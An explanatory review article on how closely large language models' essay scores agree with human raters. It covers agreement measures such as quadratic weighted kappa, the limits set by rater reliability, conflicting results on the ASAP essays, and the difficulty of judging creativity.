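# Large language models and human raters in essay scoring: agreement on overall quality, disagreement on creativity and nuance

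## How essays are scored and how agreement is measured

Automated essay scoring is the use of computer programs to score student writing. Researchers and testing companies have worked on it since the 1960s, mainly because human scoring takes a lot of time and money. After the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022, much of this work turned to large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and write text in response to written instructions. A teacher can now give such a model an essay and a scoring scale and get back a score, comments, or both. To judge the scores, researchers compare them with those of human raters, who may be teachers, examiners or specially trained readers. The result of this comparison depends a good deal on the choice of statistic and on how well the human raters agree with one another.

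### Holistic scores, analytic scores and rubrics

Raters can score an essay holistically, with one number for its overall quality, or analytically, with a separate number for each of several traits, such as organization or grammar. Either way, they normally work from a rubric, a written description of what an essay must do to earn each score.

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested models on three public collections of essays, each scored differently. ASAP 2.0 contains 24,728 persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 10, each with a single score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE contains 6,482 essays by learners of English, each with separate scores for cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. DREsS also contains learner writing, with scores for content, organization and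 language. Kucia and colleagues sort these traits into higher-order concerns, which involve the text as a whole (content, organization, cohesion), and lower-order concerns, which involve wording and correctness.

In practice, holistic and analytic scoring overlap. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (Shermis, 2024) describes the rubrics for the original ASAP essays, which six US states supplied for a 2012 scoring competition. The states labelled the rubrics for five of the eight writing tasks holistic, but raters using them had to consider several dimensions of writing before choosing one score. A holistic score therefore reflects unstated weights, and two raters can give an essay the same score for different reasons. In analytic scoring, a rater's strong impression of one trait tends to influence their scores for the others, which psychologists call the halo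 effect, so trait scores are seldom fully independent.

Because an essay's score depends partly on who reads it, high-stakes tests usually have two trained raters score each essay independently. If their scores differ by more than a point, a third, more experienced rater commonly decides the score. The final score is called the resolved score. The "human score" in a research dataset may come from one rater, the average of two or more, or an expert who resolved a disagreement. The source affects how closely a model can agree with that score.

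### From Project Essay Grade to prompted models

Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade in December 1964 and published first results in 1966. Computers could not then measure what teachers value, such as apt word choice, so the project counted things that tend to go with it, such as the share of uncommon words. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* calls the valued qualities "trins" and the countable stand-ins "proxes". Clerks typed 272 school essays onto punched cards, and a program counted 30 proxes, including commas, spelling errors and average word length. A regression then found the weights for these counts that best predicted the ratings of at least four teachers. The weighted counts correlated 0.71 with the teachers' ratings, and on essays by other students the computer's grades were indistinguishable from a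 fifth teacher's. Since 1999, the Educational Testing Service has used e-rater, which builds on this idea. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version that takes a weighted average of ten features, including error rates, organization and vocabulary level, and that served as second rater beside a human on the GMAT, a business school admission test. Later systems used neural networks such as BERT, which still had to learn from human-scored essays. A prompted model can follow written instructions instead.

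In zero-shot scoring, the model receives instructions and an essay, with no scored examples. Kucia and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions. The short version for ASAP 2.0 begins with "You are an expert essay grader" and instructs the model to give a holistic rating from 1 to 6 in whole points, treating the distance between grades as equal. For the analytic collections, it lists the trait names and the scale. The long version adds the full rubric, which for ASAP 2.0 describes every level from "clear and consistent mastery" at 6 down to "severe flaws" at 1. With either version, the model returns one number for the essay or one per trait.

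Other researchers add a few scored essays to the prompt (few-shot prompting) or also ask the model for written reasons. Kucia and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero so that results would repeat. However, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) note in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* that the models they used may still rate the same text differently at temperature zero.

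### Measures of agreement

Suppose a human rater and a model score the same five essays on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Essay | Human score | Model score | Model minus human | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | +2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays with identical scores, here 20%. Adjacent agreement is the share with scores no more than one point apart, including exact matches, here 80%. Both are easy to understand, but an uneven spread of scores can inflate them. If 80% of a class earns a 3, a model that gives every essay a 3 reaches 80% exact agreement without distinguishing between essays. For this reason, *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) ranks exact agreement below kappa, which is explained later.

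Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between model and human scores, ignoring direction. In the example it is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.0 point. Signed bias is the average of model score minus human score, so it is negative when the model scores lower than the human rater on average and positive when it scores higher. Here it is (2 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 1) / 5 = +0.2. The model is off by a full point on average but shows almost no bias, because it scores weak essays too high and strong essays too low, and these errors mostly cancel out.

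Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line. With *h* for human scores, *m* for model scores and bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum (h-\bar h)(m-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (h-\bar h)^2 \; \sum (m-\bar m)^2}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{10 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.71$$

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. The four essays that the model scored 3 share the rank of 2.5, and the result is again about 0.71. Neither measure depends on the level or spread of the scores, so both would stay the same if the model scored every essay two points lower or squeezed all its scores into half the scale.

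Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does respond to them. Li, Chen and colleagues found it to be the most common measure in this research: Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies, of which 40 reported QWK and 20 a Pearson or Spearman correlation. The formula is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D_{\text{observed}} = \sum_{i,j} O_{ij}\,(i-j)^2, \qquad D_{\text{chance}} = \sum_{i,j} E_{ij}\,(i-j)^2$$

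Here O_ij is the number of essays that got score *i* from the human rater and *j* from the model. E_ij is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated but each kept its own distribution. Each essay therefore counts by the square of the gap between its two scores. Papers often divide these squares by (N − 1)², where N is the number of score levels, but that factor cancels out. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) gives the example of an essay that human raters scored 6 out of 6. A model score of 5 is a minor disagreement and a model score of 1 is a severe one, and the formula gives the second 25 times the weight of the first. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

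The squared gaps in the table add up to 7 for the five essays. The chance figure comes from pairing every human score with every model score. The squared gaps for these 25 pairs total 55, which scales down to 11 for five essays. So QWK is 1 − 7/11, or about 0.36, roughly half the correlation.

A simpler form of the formula shows where the difference comes from. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, replaced the tables of counts with sums over the scores themselves. Rearranged in terms of the correlation *r*, the two standard deviations *s* (the usual measure of spread) and the two averages, their result becomes

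$$\kappa = \frac{2\,r\,s_h\,s_m}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

In the example, the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 and the model scores one of 0.40, while the averages differ by only 0.2. Shifting the model's average to match the human one would raise QWK from 0.36 to 0.37. Stretching the model's scores to the human spread as well would raise it to 0.71. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from score compression, the use of a narrower part of the scale than human raters use. A difference in averages can also lower QWK. If a model gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 where the human rater gave 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1 but QWK is 0.80. The formula implies that QWK cannot exceed a positive Pearson correlation, and equals it only when both the averages and the spreads match.

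Readers therefore cannot identify what went wrong from a single QWK figure. Kucia and colleagues call a model well aligned with human raters only if QWK is near 1 and signed bias is near 0, and they compare standard deviations separately to detect compression. Vaughn and Justice point out that the squared gaps also count the step from 1 to 2 the same as the step from 4 to 5, although raters may not treat the two as equal.

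Researchers label the same QWK values differently. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) treats values above 0.70 as substantial agreement and values above 0.80 as strong. Li and colleagues use an older scale from medical statistics, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is good. A QWK of 0.65 is therefore "good" for Li and colleagues but below "substantial" in the 2026 paper. Li and colleagues also found that some studies reported only their best result from many models and prompts, while others gave an average or a range, so they chose not to compute an overall mean.

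Correlation and QWK also depend on how much the essays in the sample vary in quality. If a model's score always equals the human score plus a random error with a standard deviation of one point, its correlation with human scores will be higher in a mixed group of students than in a class of similar students. In a mixed group where human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation is 1.5 / √(1.5² + 1²), or 0.83. In a class where the human standard deviation is 0.5, it is 0.5 / √(0.5² + 1²), or 0.45. QWK drops from 0.82 to 0.33. The model's errors are the same size in both groups, but in the second they are larger relative to the differences between essays. Low agreement in a selective course and high agreement on a statewide test can therefore come from equally accurate scoring. Mean absolute error is a useful check because it would be the same in both groups.

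### The ceiling set by human raters

Human scores are imperfect measurements, which limits how well anything can agree with them. The standard way to analyze this limit is to treat each rating *X* as the sum of *T*, the judgment that qualified raters share about the essay, and *E*, the part specific to one rater on one occasion. *T* is the average that a very large number of raters would give. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from *T*. If the *E* terms are independent of *T* and of each other, reliability also equals the correlation between two raters' scores, because *T* is all those scores have in common.

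Let single ratings have a reliability of 0.40, and set their total variance at 1. Then *T* has a variance of 0.40 and *E* has a variance of 0.60. Now imagine a model that tracks the shared judgment *T* perfectly. Its correlation with one rater is

$$\operatorname{corr}(T, X) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(T)\operatorname{Var}(X)}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}} = \sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$$

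Averaging several raters removes part of the noise. With three raters the variance of the peculiar part falls to 0.60 / 3 = 0.20, while the shared part stays at 0.40. The reliability of the average is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 0.67, and the perfect model correlates with it at √0.67, or about 0.82. The general rule for *k* raters with single-rater reliability ρ is the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

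The same model would thus look much better in a study that averaged three raters than in one that used a single rater. QWK cannot exceed the correlation, so these ceilings also apply to QWK.

Researchers often use the agreement between two human raters as the standard for a model. Attali and Burstein wrote that a machine's relation to a human score could never be stronger than that between two human raters. The derivation gives a higher limit, the square root of the reliability. In the example, two raters correlate at only 0.40, which puts the limit at 0.63, so a model could exceed the human figure by a wide margin and still be below the limit. A model that only matches the human figure is about as good a guide to the shared judgment as one more rater would be. That may be enough for some purposes, but it is a low standard where raters disagree a lot.

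The ceiling rests on assumptions that can fail. A model trained on one rater's scores may learn that rater's habits and exceed the ceiling. More seriously, *T* includes any biases the raters share, so a model can agree closely with them while scoring the wrong thing. Attali and Burstein note that a program that scores essays only by length can agree with human raters almost as well as they agree with each other, but is clearly not a valid measure of writing.

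Researchers can also divide an observed correlation by the square root of the human reliability to estimate what it would be against perfectly reliable ratings. Page did this in 1967, in answer to critics who expected the computer to fail on originality. Eight teachers from a group of 32 English teachers independently rated each of 256 essays on ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity. Creativity had the lowest reliability, 0.72 for the eight ratings together, which by the Spearman–Brown formula means only about 0.24 for a single teacher. Predictions from Page's 30 counts correlated at 0.66 with the creativity ratings and 0.64 with the mechanics ratings. The correction raised these figures to 0.78 for creativity (0.66 / √0.72) and 0.69 for mechanics, on which the teachers had agreed better. Page concluded that the computer's apparent trouble with creativity lay in the human ratings.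 The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a halo effect could have made the creativity ratings partly a second rating of overall quality, which the counts already predicted well. The result still shows that an error on creativity is hard to interpret without knowing how far the human raters agreed.

### Creativity, originality and nuance

Most research, including *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories*, defines creativity as the ability to produce work that is both original and suited to the task or field. Under this definition, a poem about the sea may be original, but it is not a creative answer to a question on school uniforms.

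Originality is how unusual an idea or expression is compared with what others produce. Laverghetta and colleagues divide it into uncommonness (few people would give this response), remoteness (it is far from everyday ideas) and cleverness (it is insightful or witty). They had 72 people with science or engineering degrees rate solutions to design problems on originality and on each facet. The ratings correlated with one another at between 0.45 and 0.67, so the raters distinguished the facets only partly. Elaboration is the amount of detail and development in a text or idea. It is easy to confuse with originality because a writer who develops an idea at length has more room to say something unexpected, but a long, detailed essay can still be conventional throughout.

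Nuance is a looser term for qualities that a reader can judge only in context, such as voice, irony, the subtlety of an argument, or how well an essay fits the course it was written for. An ironic sentence, for example, can have the same words as a sincere one. Rubrics often include these qualities in broader traits such as style or content, so separate scores for nuance are hard to find.

The usual method for measuring creativity in finished work is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Several experts in a field independently rate a set of products without scoring criteria, relying on their own sense of what is creative in that field. Researchers then check how far the ratings agree. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* lists Amabile's further conditions. The task must be open enough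 to allow novel responses. Judges see the products in random order and rate them against each other instead of against a fixed standard. They should also rate other dimensions, such as technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so that creativity can be distinguished from general merit. Researchers have used the technique on children's collages, college students' short stories and improvised jazz. Laverghetta and colleagues say it has good reliability and predicts later creative achievement, but that a single overall rating may hide how the judges reached it.

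This is nearly the opposite of rubric scoring, where raters agree partly because they were trained to apply the same written standard. Agreement among Amabile's judges has to come from what they already share as members of a field. If they share little, their ratings will be unreliable unless many judges' ratings are averaged. Comparing products with one another is also difficult for a zero-shot model that receives one essay at a time. A judge who has read forty essays on one topic knows which ideas are common in that group, but the model has only the essay, the instructions and what it learned from its training text, so "unusual" may mean something different for the model than for the judge.

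## How closely model scores match human overall scores

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies dating from 2023 to August 2025, in which QWK between models and human raters ranged from −0.10 (below chance) to 0.97 (almost perfect). Excluding extreme values, most QWK values and correlations were between 0.30 and 0.80. They describe this as moderate to good agreement, but it includes both models that sort essays poorly and models that agree with a human rater about as well as two trained raters agree with each other.

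Much of the variation comes from how researchers set up the test. The lowest QWK came from Bard, an early Google chatbot, with a prompt that only described the rubric. When the same researchers added example essays with scores ranging from low to high, Bard's QWK rose from −0.10 to 0.32 and ChatGPT's from 0.14 to 0.53. The correlations also cover different kinds of judgment. They range from 0.17 for GPT-3.5 scoring a single trait, the mechanics of writing, to 0.91 for GPT-4 scoring physics essays with a detailed rubric.

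Li and colleagues did not average these results because the studies used different measures, some reported dozens of figures each, and reporting was selective, as described earlier. An average would have given most weight to the studies that tried the most prompts. The studies also cover a narrow range of writing and models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of them and GPT-3.5 in 22. Fifty-three used essays in English, and only three involved elementary school students.

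### Conflicting results on the ASAP essays

Studies are easier to compare when they use the same essays. The original ASAP collection has 12,978 essays in eight sets, one for each writing task. According to *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), the average essay length in a set ranges from about 150 words where students respond to a reading passage to 650 words in one of the two narrative sets.

The Learning Agency's *Assessing ChatGPT's Writing Evaluation Skills Using Benchmark Data* (online by April 2024) reports that GPT-4 performed comparably to a human rater on overall scores, with QWK from 0.67 to 0.84. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing six GPT and Llama models on sets 1 and 7. With their standard prompt, no model exceeded a QWK of 0.30 with either human rater, while the two raters had a QWK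 of 0.72 with each other.

The table shows QWK by essay set. The GPT-4.1 figures are agreement with the first human rater.

| ASAP set | Writing task | Two human raters | GPT-4 (The Learning Agency) | GPT-4.1, no examples (Mathew and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, two examples (Mathew and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument, grade 8 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 2 | Argument, grade 10 | 0.81 | 0.84 | – | – |
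| 3 | Response to a text, grade 10 | 0.77 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 4 | Response to a text, grade 10 | 0.85 | 0.73 | – | – |
| 5 | Response to a text, grade 8 | 0.75 | 0.80 | – | – |
| 6 | Response to a text, grade 10 | 0.78 | 0.84 | – | – |
| 7 | Narrative, grade 7 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 8 | Narrative, grade 10 | 0.62 | 0.74 | – | – |

GPT-4's figure was higher than the human raters' on four sets and lower on the other four. The Learning Agency's stated range leaves out GPT-4's weakest result, 0.55 on a second score for Set 2 that covers only language conventions. The human raters reached 0.80 on that score.

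Mathew and colleagues also found no steady improvement from older to newer models. Llama 4 Scout agreed less with human raters than Llama 3 did on both ASAP sets, but more on DREsS, the collection of learner essays (0.34 against 0.19). GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 on set 1 and on DREsS, and about the same on set 7. The GPT comparison is limited evidence about progress, because GPT-5 mini is a small version of GPT-5, and its size may affect the results as well as its generation.

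### How the choice of measure changes the result

The same test can look weak or respectable depending on the measure. These are the results of Mathew and colleagues for set 1, with scores from 1 to 6, compared with the first human rater:

| Scorer | Correlation | QWK | Mean absolute error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
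| Llama 3 70B | 0.57 | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 2.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.14 | 1.20 |

Llama 3 has a correlation of 0.57, not far below the human figure, but a QWK of only 0.30. The formula linking the two measures implies that, with a gap this large, the model's scores must differ from the human scores in spread, average, or both. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) gives the standard deviation of the human scores on these essays as 0.84. If the averages were equal, Llama 3's scores would need less than a third of that spread to bring QWK down to 0.30. The mean absolute error would then be at most about 0.7 points, well below the 1.25 in the table.

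Llama 3's average must therefore have been at least a point away from the human average. Mathew and colleagues found that Llama 3 scored lower than the human raters at most score levels on this set. Adding a constant to its scores to match the human average would raise QWK to about 0.56 without changing the order of any essays. So most of the gap between the QWK of 0.30 and the correlation of 0.57 reflects harsh scoring, and the correlation measures how well the model ranks the essays.

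In an earlier study, Kundu and Barbosa, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper, found a more extreme case on the same set. GPT-3.5's scores averaged 1.90, while the human raters' scores averaged about 4.26. Because of that gap, QWK could not have exceeded 0.14 even if GPT-3.5 had put every essay in the right order. Its correlation with the first rater was 0.23, so it had not ordered them all correctly.

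More recent models show the same pattern. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, score 350 essays from each of sets 1, 2, 7 and 8. On every set, every model gave lower scores on average than the human raters did. The gap on set 1 ranged from about half a point to 2.1 points. For Llama 3.3 it was 1.3 points, close to what the formula implies for Llama 3. The two human raters' averages differed by less than 0.1 points.

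The models' rankings were much better. Depending on the essay set, the best model's scores correlated with one human rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 between the two human raters. On set 8, the model correlated more closely with that rater than the other human did. Such a model could help a teacher find the weakest essays, but a school that applied a fixed pass mark to its scores could fail many students whom human raters would pass.

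### What could explain the conflict

Harsh scoring explains why the figures from Mathew and colleagues are low, but not why The Learning Agency's are so much higher. The choice of essay sets explains little of that difference. The Learning Agency's highest figures, at 0.84, came from sets 2 and 6, but GPT-4 also reached 0.67 and 0.66 on the two sets that both teams used.

The choice of human score matters somewhat more. The Learning Agency compared GPT-4's scores with the final score, which combines the raters' judgments, while Mathew and colleagues used each rater's scores separately. The Learning Agency also reported agreement with each rater. The choice makes almost no difference on set 1 (0.66 and 0.67), but on set 7 agreement drops from 0.66 with the final score to 0.57 with one rater and 0.64 with the other.

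Example essays account for another part of the difference. The Learning Agency included a few in its prompt, while the main results of Mathew and colleagues come from a prompt without any. When Mathew and colleagues added two scored examples, GPT-4.1's agreement with human scores rose to 0.34 on set 1 and 0.30 on set 7, closing less than a third of the gap with The Learning Agency's figures.

Sampling may matter most. Mathew and colleagues used all 1,783 essays in set 1 and all 1,569 in set 7. The Learning Agency used about 300 essays in total from the eight sets, stratified by score, but does not say whether it drew equal numbers at each score level or kept the original proportions. Drawing equal numbers would give the sample a much larger share of very weak and very strong essays than the full set has, which would raise agreement.

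Sampling equal numbers of essays at each score could raise measured agreement substantially. On the full set 1, GPT-4.1 with two examples correlates with the first human rater at 0.51, and the human scores have a standard deviation of 0.84. In a sample with equal numbers of essays at each score from 1 to 6, the standard deviation would be 1.71. If the model's scores kept the same relation to human scores, with the same scatter, the correlation would rise to about 0.77. QWK cannot exceed the correlation, so a QWK of 0.67 would be possible in that sample but not on the full set.

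Stratified sampling would also affect the comparison with human raters. The Learning Agency reports agreement of 0.72 between the two human raters on both set 1 and set 7, the same figures that Mathew and colleagues calculated from the complete sets. This suggests that The Learning Agency took the human figures from all the essays and the GPT-4 figures from its sample. If the sample was more varied than the complete sets, high agreement was easier for GPT-4 to reach than for the human raters.

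The sample was also small, with about 40 essays per set if they were spread evenly. Rangel and Davalos (2026) found in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* that with 50 essays, the 95% confidence interval typically extends 0.18 on either side of the QWK estimate, so the true value behind an estimate of 0.67 could be near 0.50.

The effects of score range and model version are harder to judge. Researchers report Set 7 totals on scales of 0 to 12, 0 to 15 or 0 to 24, depending on how they combine traits and raters. The range does not affect QWK if human and model scores use the same one, but a model may place essays differently on a different scale. Kundu and Barbosa specified a range of 0 to 15, although no human total exceeded 12, and Llama 2 returned totals as high as 26.

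GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are also different models, and even small version changes can shift scores. In Sunkavalli's tests on Portuguese exam essays, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points out of 1,000 and reduced QWK from 0.36 to 0.25.

Neither team ran the other's model, prompt or sample, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. The figures from Mathew and colleagues are the better guide to what happens when a teacher gives a model only a rubric and an essay, because they come from complete sets and a published prompt. The Learning Agency's results show that a model from the same family can do much better under more favorable conditions, but they don't show which conditions are needed.

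### Second-language and classroom writing

Early results for second-language writing were fairly encouraging. In *Rating Short L2 Essays on the CEFR Scale with GPT-4*, Yancey, Laflair and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate short essays from a high-stakes English test on a European scale of language proficiency. When the prompt included scored examples, GPT-4 performed almost as well as established automated scoring systems. However, its agreement with human raters varied with the test taker's first language, so agreement could be weaker for some groups than the overall figure suggests.

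Later studies reach more cautious conclusions. Suhan and Wolf (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Human, Automated Scoring Model, and GPT-4 Ratings*, used 1,908 responses to three tasks on the TOEFL Junior Writing test for young English learners. They prompted GPT-4 in two ways and compared its scores with human ratings and with those from the test's existing scoring system. GPT-4's performance varied by measure, task type and test form. This would be a problem for a testing company, since students who take different forms need comparable scores.

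*Comparing English Essay Scoring*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, compares ChatGPT-4o with human raters on 1,244 essays by non-native writers, taken from a Cambridge collection. The correlation between model and human scores was 0.58. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores the raters share, was 0.54. The largest systematic differences were at the extremes of the scale. Both correlations are in the middle of the range that Li and colleagues found, although GPT-4o is newer than most of the models in their review.

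For school writing in the United States, the most detailed early test is by Tate, Warschauer and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*. They used GPT-3.5 because it was free and teachers were likely to use it. The prompt told the model to act as a secondary school teacher and gave it the criteria for the top score, but no example essays. The 1,786 essays came from three sources:

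| Essays | Number | Human average | GPT-3.5 average | Weighted kappa, model and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History arguments from sources | 493 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 0.52 |
| Arguments about literature | 344 | 2.69 | 2.71 | 0.23 |
| Persuasive essays from the public PERSUADE collection | 949 | 3.38 | 3.36 | 0.52 |

Two human raters reached 0.79 on the history essays. Tate and colleagues used different weights from QWK, so these figures can be compared with one another but only roughly with those from other studies.

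The literature essays show the opposite problem from Llama 3 on ASAP. The human and model averages are almost the same, and so are the spreads (0.85 for human raters and 0.77 for the model), but agreement is poor. The model must have ranked the essays quite differently from the human raters, since harsh scoring or compression cannot explain the poor agreement. A school that compared only class averages would not have noticed the disagreement.

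Tate and colleagues also report that the model was within one point of the human score on 76% of the history essays, against 74% for two human raters. The comparison is doubtful because human raters were within one point of each other 92% of the time in the original scoring of the larger group of essays from which this sample came.

The model agreed less with human raters on essays by students still learning English. On the history essays, weighted kappa was 0.40 for English learners and 0.51 for other students, while human raters agreed with each other about equally well on both groups. Only 65 of the writers were English learners, but the persuasive essays showed a similar difference (0.43 against 0.52). In a follow-up on the combined essays in March 2024, GPT-4 raised agreement from 0.52 to 0.58 for other students but only from 0.36 to 0.37 for English learners. The average gap between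 model and human scores did not differ significantly between the groups, so the model did not clearly score English learners more harshly or leniently as a group.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement depended on the model, the prompt and the institution.

### Tests of newer models

Most of these studies used models that are at least one generation old. In the broadest test of recent models, from November 2026, Rangel and Davalos gave 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the same 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0. Each model received the official rubric and returned a score from 1 to 6 with a one-sentence reason for each essay.

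Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between model and human scores ranged from 0.27 for gpt-oss-20b to 0.60 for GLM-5.2, with a median of 0.48. None of the 18 models reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in real tests, or the 0.745 reported for two human raters on this collection. The models matched the human score exactly on 36% to 49% of essays and came within one point on 82% to 95%. The second range overstates agreement because human raters gave 85% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, so giving every essay a 3 would also come within one point on 85%. The typical model was off by two points or more on about one essay in eleven.

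Newer and larger models did not reliably match human scores more closely. GLM-5.3 reached 0.50, down from 0.60 for its predecessor, and MiniMax-M3 reached 0.39, down from 0.50 for MiniMax-M2.7, although Kimi-K2.6 improved slightly on K2.5. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.58 and was statistically tied with GLM-5.2, which has 24 times as many parameters. These results support what Mathew and colleagues found with older models. Improving a model's general ability does not guarantee that it will agree more closely with a particular group of human raters.

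The proprietary models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 matched human scores most closely, at 0.75 and 0.73, which is about as well as two human raters agree with each other. However, Rangel and Davalos tested these models on only 50 essays, and the confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85. That range includes the 0.61 scored by the best open-weight model on the same essays. The result is promising but needs to be confirmed on a larger sample.

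Essay topic affected agreement about as much as the choice of model did. Median quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.38 for essays on driverless cars and 0.58 for essays on car-free cities. A school that tests a model on one assignment therefore cannot assume the same level of agreement on the next.

Rangel and Davalos also tried a formula based only on word count. After they set its score boundaries with 100 human-scored essays, it reached a QWK of 0.69 on the rest, higher than any of the 18 models scoring without such help. Human scores on ASAP 2.0 rise strongly with length, and methods that follow those scores more closely get a higher QWK. A model could therefore have a lower QWK partly because it gives length less weight, which many teachers would not consider a fault.

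Some of these results can be checked against earlier ones because the prompts and essays were similar. On ASAP 2.0, Kucia and colleagues had earlier found QWK of about 0.30 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.26 for gpt-oss-20b, and Rangel and Davalos found 0.32 and 0.27. Two teams using similar methods can evidently reproduce agreement figures, which makes it more likely that the conflict over the original ASAP essays comes from how the tests were designed.

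A British study is more favorable to models. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used answers to mock exams for the GCSE, which students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners independently marked each answer, and 899 of the answers were in English Language. GPT-5.5, given only the question, the mark scheme and a one-line instruction, had an average QWK of 0.75 with the two examiners, compared with 0.65 between the examiners themselves.

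If the reliability of one examiner's marks is 0.65, the ceiling described earlier is √0.65, or about 0.81, so 0.75 is high but plausible. The 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage was 0.04 to 0.14.

The English results rest on only eight questions, and GPT-5.5 was the best of several models tested on the same answers, so its lead may be partly luck. Fox and colleagues also chose answers that span the full range of attainment, which tends to raise agreement. All three researchers work for Medly AI, which supplied the mock exams. Still, the study compares models and examiners on the same answers, which The Learning Agency apparently did not do.

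### Why public benchmarks may flatter models

Li and colleagues noticed that studies on standard collections such as ASAP and TOEFL11 tended to report higher agreement than studies of smaller classroom tasks. One possible reason is that the models' training data included the essays and their scores, which in ASAP's case have been public since 2012. A model could then partly recall an essay's score instead of assessing the essay. It might also have learned from the many papers that describe the essays, rubrics and typical scores.

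The Learning Agency suspected that GPT-4 had already seen the public ASAP essays, because it did well on ASAP but poorly when asked to divide PERSUADE essays into claims, evidence and other parts, matching only 33% of the parts that human readers had marked. This contrast is weak evidence because dividing an essay into parts is a different task from scoring it, and might have been harder for GPT-4 even if it had seen none of the essays. Exposure also cannot easily explain the conflicting results on ASAP, since the models that Mathew and colleagues tested had the same opportunity to learn from the public essays.

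Sunkavalli tested more directly whether the models had seen the essays in training, by giving each model the first 150 words of an essay and comparing its continuation with the real one. Artificial essays served as a control. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection showed signs of memorization. This makes word-for-word recall less likely, but a model that can't reproduce an essay could still have learned which features earned high scores on that task.

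Unpublished essays are a better safeguard. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays that were not in the public release. The prompt included an example essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received that score. GPT-4o still gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s. The study compares averages and distributions but does not report QWK, so it cannot show how much agreement would have changed on public essays.

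Agreement with human scores is not consistently higher on public essays than on private ones. In tests by Tate and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did as well on history essays from a research project as on the public PERSUADE essays, but much worse on literature essays. The high GCSE figures came from a company's own mock exams. Prior exposure may still raise some results, but it does not fully explain why agreement varies.

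Agreement can also be higher on public benchmarks even if the model has never seen the essays, because benchmarks usually have trained raters and a wider mix of students than a single class. Researchers can also try many prompts and report the best result. A teacher with thirty essays on a new assignment has none of these advantages, and would have to score some of the essays by hand to find out how closely the model's scores match their own.

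## Why models mark strong essays too low and weak essays too high

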